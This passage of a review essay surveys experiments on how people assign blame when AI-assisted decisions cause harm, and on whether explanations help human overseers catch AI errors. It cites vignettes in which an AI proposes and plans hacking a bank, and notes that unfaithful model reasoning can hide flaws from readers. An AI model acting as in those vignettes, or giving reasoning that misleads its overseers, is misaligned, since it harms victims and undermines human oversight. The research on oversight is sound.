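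Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles. When the AI suggested making money and Henry decided to hack the bank, he received 94 points of blame, 20 more than the AI had received for the same choice. When the AI ordered the hack and Henry carried it out, he received 87, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed him. The gap between human and AI was twice as wide for following orders as for choosing the hack, which makes sense if people think a human can refuse an order and a machine can't. That belief may also explain why Meier and colleagues found no difference between humans and machines, since their machines acted autonomously.

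These findings suggest that, in a case like the refused loan, people would probably blame the bank if a trace showed that it had told the model to penalise certain postcodes, because that resembles misuse. If the trace showed that the model had found the pattern by itself, people might put more of the blame on the AI, and also on the developer if they knew about the developer's failings.

### Adding a developer, or a second component

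Both stories that include a developer also describe what it did wrong. In the misuse version, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the misalignment version, the developer had not tested the system properly. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both, even though they thought the developer who had seen the test results was much better able to foresee the harm (81 points, compared with 62). A company may therefore gain little by avoiding tests to keep incriminating results off its records.

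Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer to the misalignment story reduced ratings of both how much the user had caused the harm (from 50.9 to 38.1) and how much he was to blame (from 49.7 to 36.4). Ratings of the AI did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that adding a human to the story affects judgments only of the other humans.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The AI's blame also fell, from 74 to 68, and the statistical analysis did not show that the user's blame fell reliably more. The comparison is also between experiments whose stories differed in other ways. Only the earlier story said that Henry wanted the money for a political campaign. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, which had neither the campaign nor a developer, Henry received 45 points of blame. Compared with that experiment, his blame was about 9 points lower when the developer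 was present, a difference that could easily be chance with groups of 50 and 78 people. However, the later story added that Henry had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping, which should have raised his blame and may have hidden part of the developer's effect.

Another change to the story lowered the user's blame more convincingly. In the last experiment, participants read that the AI had two components, a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. In the misalignment version, Henry's blame was only 28 points, compared with 45 in the first experiment, even though he had done nothing different. Participants gave the language model 70 points of blame and the tool 79. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across the components and leave less for the user, although the separate scales did not require participants to divide a fixed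 total.

This description only explains in a few sentences how such systems are built, so it is not a trace. But it is about as close as these experiments come to showing people the inside of an AI, and it substantially changed how they judged the human involved. A mechanistic trace with dozens of labelled parts might likewise reduce the blame placed on a loan officer, by giving people more things to blame. It probably would not reduce the blame placed on someone who had ordered the harm, because in the misuse version the extra detail made no significant difference to the user's blame.

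### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that operators tend to absorb blame for systems they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she writes, the nearest human in a highly automated system may take the moral and legal blame for a failure and so protect the technology. This can happen without anyone intending it, because of how the system divides control and how the press reports accidents.

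One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that the managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

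Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that people judged them as if they had the information and control that the designers and managers had denied them. Case studies like this one can show that crumple zones occur, but not how common they are.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) comes closer to a test. In its two experiments, 780 people read about a hospital's AI triage tool that misclassifies a patient, who dies. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital's board. The second experiment varied whether the hospital had meaningful human control of the tool. Such control requires that someone involved understand the system, which is the tracing condition, and that the system respond to the reasons the relevant people consider decisive. When the hospital lacked such control, participants held the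 IT staff and the board more responsible, but held the nurse equally responsible either way.

In the first experiment, participants also rated the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to authorise every decision or only step in when necessary. The ratings changed sharply only when the system ran without her. If a bank, for example, moves its loan officers from approving each refusal to glancing at a dashboard, they may be able to notice far less while the public still holds them just as responsible.

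The experiments support one half of Elish's claim. People assign a human more responsibility when she works with a machine, and they don't excuse her when the people above her have failed. But they also blame those people. Participants blamed the board and the designers more when the controls were poor, and in Carro and Lagnado's misalignment story, the developer received more than twice as much blame as the user. Participants in Lima and colleagues' experiments also blamed developers and deployers heavily.

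It is also hard to say when an operator's share is too large. Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as correct in their stories, since neither team member had done anything that stood out. Someone who agrees with Coeckelbergh that machines cannot bear responsibility would object that the human's share was too small, at least if the slider has no option for anyone else.

The difference between the press reports and the experiments may be due to what people know. Experimenters studying a negligent developer tell participants that the developer was negligent. After a real accident, the operator's actions often come out first, because they happened last and the system recorded them, whereas a manager's decision to ignore a warning may take months to become known. A log that covers only the final exchange between the operator and the AI could therefore help to create a crumple zone, even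 if every entry is accurate.

### A record that the AI was right

In radiology, AI systems now flag possible abnormalities on medical scans. *Radiologist burnout*, a review article, reports that some institutions keep a permanent log of the AI's findings with the images. If a radiologist misses something and the patient sues, the patient's lawyers may be able to show what the AI had found.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The radiologist's error was the same in every version of a case, but the versions differed in whether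 an AI had also examined the scan, what it had found, and whether jurors learned how often it was wrong.

In the brain case, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. That share fell to half when an AI had also missed the bleeding and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

The flag could have counted against the radiologist in two ways. It warned him, which gave him a specific reason to look again, and it suggested that the bleeding was visible on the scan, since a machine had detected it. Either makes him seem more able to have known about the bleeding and prevented the harm. In Malle and colleagues' Path Model, these judgments are decisive for blame when harm is unintended.

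The effect of other kinds of trace depends on whether jurors respond mainly to the warning or to the fact that a machine could find the error. A trace first produced after a lawsuit begins should do an operator little harm in the first case, but might be nearly as damaging as a flag on the screen in the second. Bernstein and colleagues' versions do not separate these possibilities, because whenever the AI found the bleeding, the radiologist knew of the finding.

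Telling jurors the AI's error rate also changed their verdicts. In the version where the AI missed the bleeding, some jurors learned its false omission rate, which is how often a patient has an abnormality when the AI reports none. The proportion siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it isn't.

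His explanation works well for a radiologist who overrules a flag, because ignoring a flag is more reasonable if the AI often raises false alarms. It is less obvious why the false omission rate should help a radiologist who agreed with the AI, since a strict juror might say that a doctor who knows the AI sometimes misses bleeding should have looked harder. Perhaps jurors took the rate as a sign that such bleeding is hard for doctors to find too. If so, they were still asking what the radiologist could have known, but they used the AI's record as evidence of how hard the task was.

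### A reading before the AI's

The same group then tested whether a change to the radiologist's routine would protect him. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of a paper published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, describes an experiment with 282 people. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving a blood-thinning drug. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then again with it.

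Of the 142 jurors who read about a single reading, 106 (74.7%) found that he had failed in his duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read about two readings. The difference of about 22 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), though with samples of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points.

The second radiologist had received the same warning and had, if anything, more opportunity to find the bleeding. The record may have helped him because it showed that he had found nothing when he read the scan before seeing the AI's result, which made the bleeding look harder to detect. Jurors may also have thought that he took more care. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the study did not investigate the reasons. The study also changed both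 the number of readings and whether one came before the AI's result, so a second reading alone might have been enough to help him. According to AJMC (2026), a trade publication, nobody yet knows whether a double reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

In both experiments the jurors judged only the radiologist and could not blame the hospital that bought the AI or the company that made it. The results therefore show how a record changes the blame placed on the operator, but not whether others are blamed less when the operator is blamed more. The participants also decided alone from a short written story, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, though lawyers negotiating a settlement presumably consider how a jury would interpret the record.

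These judgments give doctors a reason to go along with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects doctors to protect themselves by ordering follow-up tests, which cost patients money and cause them discomfort. In an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, participants also judged physicians less liable when they had accepted the AI's advice, even if it recommended non-standard care.

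Unlike these radiologists, the loan officer accepted a score that was wrong. Her case is closer to the one in which the AI also missed the bleeding. There, the record of the AI's mistake did not harm the radiologist and may have helped him slightly. A log showing that the model rated the applicant as a bad risk might protect the officer in the same way.

Recording her own assessment before seeing the score would be riskier for her. If she had noted "refuse", the log would suggest that the problem was hard to spot. If she had noted "approve" and then changed her mind when the low score appeared, the log would show that she had reached the right answer herself and abandoned it. That record would probably be the most damaging one she could leave, and the most useful to the applicant.

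## How explanations change an overseer's own sense of responsibility

An operator's own sense of responsibility matters separately from how jurors and survey participants judge her, because it may affect how carefully she works. A loan officer who regards a refusal as her own decision has more reason to check the model's score than one who thinks she is only passing on the model's decision.

An explanation could make an overseer feel more or less responsible. On Baum and colleagues' account, it makes the decision more fully hers, because once she can see why the model rejected someone, she chooses whether to go along with it. But an explanation could also make the model look like a competent colleague who has already thought the case through. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that computer interfaces can act as a "moral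 buffer", letting people distance themselves from the harm they do. Cummings was thinking mainly of weapons, and drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 70% of people refused to give electric shocks to someone they could see, but only 35% refused when the person was out of sight.

### Explanations in a pricing task

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in an online experiment with 200 people. Each participant judged whether twelve cars were worth more or less than $15,000, and could change each answer after seeing an AI's recommendation. For 102 of them, the recommendation came with a SHAP feature attribution for a few of the car's features. The other 98 saw only the recommendation. The AI was originally right about 98% of the time, so the researchers altered its input data to make half of its recommendations wrong.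 Participants never learned how well they had done.

The researchers counted how often participants gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one (a harmful switch) and how often they gave up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one (a helpful switch). Participants made an average of 1.0 harmful and 0.6 helpful switches across the twelve cars. Participants then rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

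Matschak and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which explanations make the AI seem more transparent. In the model, perceived transparency affects harmful switches both directly and through two other attitudes.

| Path in the model | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations → perceived transparency | 0.192 | 0.006 |
| Perceived transparency → harmful switches, directly | −0.255 | 0.045 |
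| Perceived transparency → trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 | < 0.001 |
| Perceived transparency → responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 | < 0.001 |
| Trust in the AI's competence → harmful switches | 0.265 | 0.019 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI → harmful switches | 0.327 | < 0.001 |

The coefficients appear to be in standard deviations. If so, the last row means that people who assigned the AI one standard deviation more responsibility tended to make about a third of a standard deviation more harmful switches, with the other factors in the model held constant.

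Trust and assigned responsibility are mediators, meaning steps through which one thing is supposed to influence another. The size of an indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along its path. Here both indirect effects are positive while the direct effect is negative, a pattern known as competitive mediation. Adding the three gives the total:

$$-0.255 + (0.796 \times 0.265) + (0.664 \times 0.327) = -0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173$$

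On this reading, seeing how the AI works helps people resist its bad advice, but it also makes them trust the AI more and treat the outcome as the AI's doing, and these two effects together outweigh the benefit. The total for helpful switches was almost the same (0.174), although none of the separate paths was statistically significant. So people who found the AI more transparent followed it more often, apparently whether or not it was right.

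### Why this is weak evidence of cause

Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations. Perceived transparency, trust and assigned responsibility were attitudes that participants already had or formed during the task, so the links between them are correlations. Someone who generally likes AI may rate it as clear, competent and responsible, and also follow its advice, without any of these causing the others. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, and knowledge and use of AI, but these may not capture general enthusiasm for it.

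The order of events is also a problem, because participants answered the questionnaire after pricing the cars. One item read "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation". A participant who had changed several prices on the AI's advice had good reason to agree, because it was true. Following the AI may therefore have led people to call it responsible, rather than the reverse. The researchers tested some alternative models, but none in which following the AI came first.

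The direct benefit of transparency is fragile too. The raw correlation between perceived transparency and harmful switches is positive (0.139), and the coefficient becomes negative only after controlling for trust and assigned responsibility. Transparency and trust were closely correlated (0.774), so their effects are hard to separate, and the p-value of 0.045 is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

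The randomised comparison avoids these problems, but it shows much less. Going by the correlations Matschak and colleagues report, people who saw explanations rated the AI about 0.8 points more transparent on a seven-point scale. They assigned it only about 0.3 points more responsibility and made about 0.3 more harmful switches per person. With 200 participants, the last two differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore suggests how explanations might weaken an overseer's sense of responsibility, but it doesn't establish that they do.

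The questionnaire also did not measure how responsible participants felt. People can assign more responsibility to the AI without keeping less for themselves, as the separate ratings of blame in experiments by Lima and colleagues and by Mara and colleagues showed. Another item measured whether participants thought the AI should get "credit for most of what was accomplished", which is an odd way to measure blame. People who knew they had mispriced half the cars might have answered quite differently.

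### One option or six

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked people directly about their own responsibility after something had gone wrong. Their 274 participants oversaw a delivery drone that normally flew itself. They watched ten short videos of the drone running into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and each time had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all those on offer. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

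In the first nine flights, the right action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one. They then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

People who could select only one action felt much less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action were also more accurate in the first nine flights, but having two actions was no better for accuracy than having six.

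Overseers who felt less responsible did not clearly hold anyone else more responsible. Ratings of the developer stayed about the same in every group. Faas and colleagues report the same for the AI in their abstract, but their results include a significant difference in its ratings between the groups with one and six options. They did not ask about the organisation running the drone, and an overseer with a single button might hold it responsible. If she would not, the study has found something like a responsibility gap in people's feelings, where the overseer feels less responsible without seeming to hold anyone else more responsible.

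Participants with one option also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had understood the situation less well. The second result is more surprising, because all the groups had watched the same videos and seen the same sensor readings. Perhaps people pay less attention to information when they can't act on it, and the group with one option did decide faster. If so, an explanation might do little for a loan officer whose software only lets her confirm a refusal. She could read that the applicant's postcode had lowered the applicant's score by 25 points and still feel that the decision had nothing to do with her.

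That is an extrapolation, since nobody in the experiment received an explanation of why the AI had ruled an action out. The result for two options is more worrying. No one could have prevented the final crash, yet people with a choice felt responsible for it, presumably because they thought another action might have worked. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which keep overseers feeling responsible without real control. An overseer in that position would be in Elish's moral crumple zone and might well think she deserved the blame.

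### Does expecting to answer for a decision make people check?

Feeling responsible may also change how overseers behave. If people check a machine more carefully when they expect to answer for the result, the prospect of blame has some benefit even before any harm occurs.

Researchers have mostly studied this through automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for information. It produces two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the aid did not report it. A commission error occurs when someone follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence that it is wrong.

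*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how common both were among students doing a simplified flight task. Students had to respond to gauges and to markers on a map, and some had an automated aid that told them when to act. The aid failed to report six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were.

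Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors. Among 39 students, the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. These correlations are strong, but they have the same weakness as Matschak and colleagues' results, because the students answered after the task, when those who had relied on the aid would naturally say so.

A randomized experiment published in 2000 gives better evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Psychologists call this accountability, and it is closer to answerability than to blame. According to Cummings, participants who expected to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and did better overall. The benefit seems to have depended on what they had to answer for. *Check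 the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to responsibility for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions.

Earlier work by overlapping teams had been less clear. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less bias among people who perceived themselves as accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. A sense of accountability may help only if it comes from within, or careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

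The closest study to an independent replication is Shah and Bliss's (2017) *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, but it is only a partial one. In it, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but not if they were accountable. This fits the idea that accountable people notice when an aid is unreliable, but it is not a general reduction in errors.

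In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) could find only two published experiments on accountability in work with automation, from 2000 and 2017. Wilkins noted that an authority figure had been present in earlier research, and so tested accountability without one. Forty participants played a computer simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterward, and the others were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, all three about how they played. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, the measure meant to confirm that the group expecting an interview felt more accountable.

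### A legal notice that changed little

Kupfer and colleagues tested something closer to what an employer might do. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the researchers had planted three errors that participants could find only by opening the more detailed pages. One group received a notice, citing European data protection law, that its members had to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the decision, and would later answer questions about their reasoning. The researchers warned a second group that such systems make errors, and gave a third only basic instructions.

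People who had read the notice agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for the group with basic instructions). But the software's record of their clicks, page visits and time showed no significant increase in checking, and they did not choose better applicants. This is a reason for caution about any study that relies on what overseers say about themselves.

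The warning about errors had more effect. For the first job, people who received it opened an average of 15.2 pages at one level of detail, compared with 8.3 in the group with basic instructions. Skitka reports a similar contrast in another flight experiment. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, while telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference.

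Neither group in the hiring study made significantly better choices than the group with basic instructions. The task left little room for improvement, because all three groups averaged more than four correct applicants out of five. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility improves performance when people must answer for how they decided, but not when they must answer only for the result. This explanation doesn't quite fit their notice, which told people to expect questions about their reasoning. Their other suggestion, that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, seems more plausible.

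Accountability can probably reduce automation bias, but the evidence comes mainly from students in flight or combat simulations, and just telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Matschak and colleagues recommend reminding users that the final decision is theirs and requiring them to say why they accepted an AI's explanation, but they tested neither idea. Kupfer and colleagues' results give little support to the reminder on its own, and requiring reasons seems more likely to work.

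The effect of accountability also depends on whom the overseer must answer to. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock in which accountability helped most when people knew about it before deciding and had to answer to an unknown audience. A loan officer usually knows her audience. If her manager questions her every time she overrides the model's score and never when she approves it, agreeing with the model is her safest course. Bernstein and colleagues' mock jurors gave radiologists a similar reason to agree. Expecting blame would then make her more deferential, and she would use an explanation mainly as something to write in the file.

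### Choosing not to know

An overseer who worries about what an explanation will reveal can also choose not to open it. Chan (2026) studied this choice in lending in *Preference for Explainable AI*. In the main experiment, as described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants played loan officers allocating a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classed one as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and, in many versions, whether to see an explanation of it.

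About 80% of participants looked at the prediction, but only about 45% looked at the explanation when they had the chance. The difference depended partly on how Chan paid them. Participants who earned more if the borrower repaid were more likely than those without that incentive to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation, especially if they knew that the explanation might involve race and gender. In one version that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants without the incentive.

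Chan describes the pattern as consistent with "willful ignorance", in which people who stood to gain from a biased prediction preferred not to find out that it was biased. The gap between the two pay schemes almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. If people paid for repayment had wanted only the information that would earn them money, they should have skipped every kind of explanation equally. Looking could also cost participants money, because they were more likely to override the AI's profitable recommendation when an explanation showed that it had penalised borrowers for being women or not being white.

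The option to skip an explanation complicates the case for explanation as a remedy. In Baum and colleagues' hiring example, Herbert can no longer plead ignorance once he has read the explanation. Chan's participants could anticipate this, and by skipping the explanation they kept the excuse, or at least the feeling of having one. Under Malle and colleagues' Path Model, other people should not accept that excuse, because a person who could have learned of a problem with one click had the capacity to prevent the harm. Chan did not test how others would judge the choice or ask participants whether they were trying to avoid blame. They might have been protecting their opinion of themselves, which would give them a reason to skip the explanation even if nobody else could find out.

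The participants were also only playing loan officers. A real loan officer with a large bonus at stake may have a stronger motive to avoid the explanations, but she could also lose her job if a regulator asks why she never opened them.

However, self-protection cannot account for most of the skipping. More than half of the participants who could see an explanation declined it, and pay changed that share by only about 10 points. A second experiment, in which fairness and profit did not conflict, suggests a more ordinary reason. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the unemployment was the reason for the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

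The amount participants would pay for the explanation then fell by 25.6%, although it should have risen. If the gap had caused the label, they now knew that the AI had misread the gap and that they could disregard the label. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan walked them through this logic. Most people apparently did not see that an explanation would help them use what they already knew.

A loan officer who has met the applicant and knows why her income dipped may make the same mistake. If the bank's log later shows that the officer never opened the explanation, a court might suspect the officer of avoiding it on purpose, when the officer thought she knew enough without it.

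## Whether explanations help overseers catch errors

Even if the loan officer opens the explanation, she can still accept a wrong score (overreliance) or reject a right one. Measuring oversight therefore takes two numbers, the share of the model's wrong outputs that people reject and the share of its right outputs that they accept. Experiments often emphasise a single number instead, the share of final decisions that were correct.

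### How accuracy can hide missed errors

In an invented case, a credit model makes recommendations on 100 applications and gets 20 wrong. The officer can only approve or refuse each application, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 90% and 60%.

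| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 80 |

With explanations, the officer catches 8 of the model's errors instead of 12. She agrees with the model more often but is worse at telling when she should, since the gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong advice has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 30. A bank that looked only at the last row would conclude that the explanations were working, even though an officer who accepted every recommendation unread would also make 80 correct decisions.

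More generally, let $p$ be the proportion of cases in which the model is right. If explanations raise the acceptance of right advice by $\Delta_R$ and of wrong advice by $\Delta_W$, accuracy changes by

$$p\,\Delta_R - (1-p)\,\Delta_W$$

Here that is (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = 4 percentage points. A better model's errors count for less in this sum, so accuracy is least useful as a measure of oversight when the model is good. Counting only the errors caught would be no better, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all 20.

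With explanations, the officer misses four more errors but follows eight more correct recommendations. The bank might reasonably accept that trade, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who bears it. But if the bank employs the officer to catch bad scores, the explanations have made the officer worse at that job.

### Early findings and the cost of checking

By 2021, several experiments had found that explanations did not prevent overreliance on AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos cite five studies, including one by Bansal and colleagues, as evidence that people did worse with wrong AI advice than with no AI, even when the advice came with an explanation. They suggest that people mostly decide by mental shortcuts and so don't analyse each explanation.

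Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's work. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* illustrates their reasoning with an earlier reading-comprehension experiment. Participants could check the AI's answer by doing the reading themselves or by examining its summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so, unsurprisingly, participants just accepted the answer. On this view, explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task. For example, following a route drawn through a maze is easier than finding the way out.

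Most explanations of a credit score don't show a loan officer whether the score is right. A feature attribution may show that the applicant's postcode lowered her score by 25 points, but the officer still has to work out whether she would repay. Fok and Weld (2024) made a similar point in a review subtitled "Explanations rarely enable complementary performance". Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

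### Rationales that persuade

Language models have made explanations far more readable. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps overseers, using 228 evaluators who screened 48 real entries in a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social ventures. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions, some without AI help and others with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, either alone or with a written rationale.

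An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, reports that evaluators followed recommendations based on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when they came with a rationale. For recommendations based on objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. This pattern held for both the 72 experts and the 156 volunteers from the wider community. It fits the idea that the effort of checking matters, since evaluators can look up a fact but have no similar way to check a fluently written opinion.

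The extra compliance did not improve the decisions. Evaluators were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including some for entries that an independent expert panel thought should have advanced. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version of the paper, in which bare recommendations improved the quality of decisions but rationales did not. In that version, rationales suppressed "productive overrides", where an evaluator correctly rejects flawed advice, and led evaluators to turn away substantially more good entries. The 2025 version found that both kinds of AI help were better than none, so the harm done by rationales may depend on the analysis, but neither version found that rationales improved on bare recommendations.

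An expert panel is an imperfect standard for judging untried ideas. Still, mistaken rejections are the errors an organisation is least likely to discover, because a rejected entry, like a refused loan, has no chance to succeed.

Some evaluators did use the rationales critically. Those who clicked more while considering a recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when it came with a rationale. They may have found flaws by looking closely, or disagreed from the start and looked for support.

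*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment using tasks with known answers. Each of 320 people made 20 predictions, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The model gave its prediction before its explanation, so the explanation justified the prediction rather than showing the reasoning that led to it.

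Explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). Neutral explanations increased this most clearly. Extremely persuasive explanations increased it less, perhaps because participants found them overdone, and also slowed people down. In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones.

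The formula above shows why accuracy barely reflected this. The model was right about 70% of the time, so a 5-point rise in acceptance of both right and wrong predictions would have raised accuracy by only (0.7 × 5) − (0.3 × 5) = 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Participants also found out after every decision whether they had been right, which should have helped them learn when to distrust the AI, whereas a loan officer has to wait months or years for that feedback.

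People may follow explained advice partly because they read the explanation instead of checking the advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. Participants liked the explanations, but their acceptance of the AI's advice did not change significantly, so the shift in attention did no measurable harm in this case. Matschak and colleagues' pricing task suggested that people may also rely too much on an AI because they treat the outcome as its responsibility.

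### Finding the flaw in written reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether people notice bad reasoning, which is not quite the same as whether they follow bad advice. The researchers showed each of 800 people one moral scenario, with an image and a text, along with an AI's verdict and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system.

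| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions but missed about 60% of the omissions. 15.5% also reported an error in sound reasoning, which suggests that some of the correct answers were guesses and that real detection rates were a little lower. Omissions were also the most common kind of error the researchers found in the unaltered reasoning of six models.

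Unfaithful reasoning is probably even harder to catch by reading. By comparing the text with the scenario, an attentive reader could spot the omissions that Park and colleagues studied, but an unfaithful argument may have no visible gap.

Trust was strongly correlated with agreement (r = 0.82), and people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error (r = −0.29). Park and colleagues conclude that trust mainly reflects whether people like the answer. This is plausible, but participants looked for errors first, so finding one could also have led them to disagree. The evidence on tone is stronger because the researchers assigned tone at random. Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "it is evident that", cut the odds of reporting an error by nearly 40% compared with neutral wording, but left agreement and trust about the same.

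A different layout might make errors easier to see. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning on problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering. Each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error, and tried to identify the faulty step.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
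|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A reusable template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures, although slightly more people preferred the format with a plan. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms. Asking overseers which display they like is therefore a poor way to choose one.

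The percentages are imprecise because each format's figures are based on at most 50 judgments. The 95.5% also comes from unusually easy conditions. The reasoning averaged about four steps, and participants could compare it with other versions of the same solution, some of them correct. A loan officer would see only one version of the reasoning, probably a much longer one.

### When the reader can use what she reads

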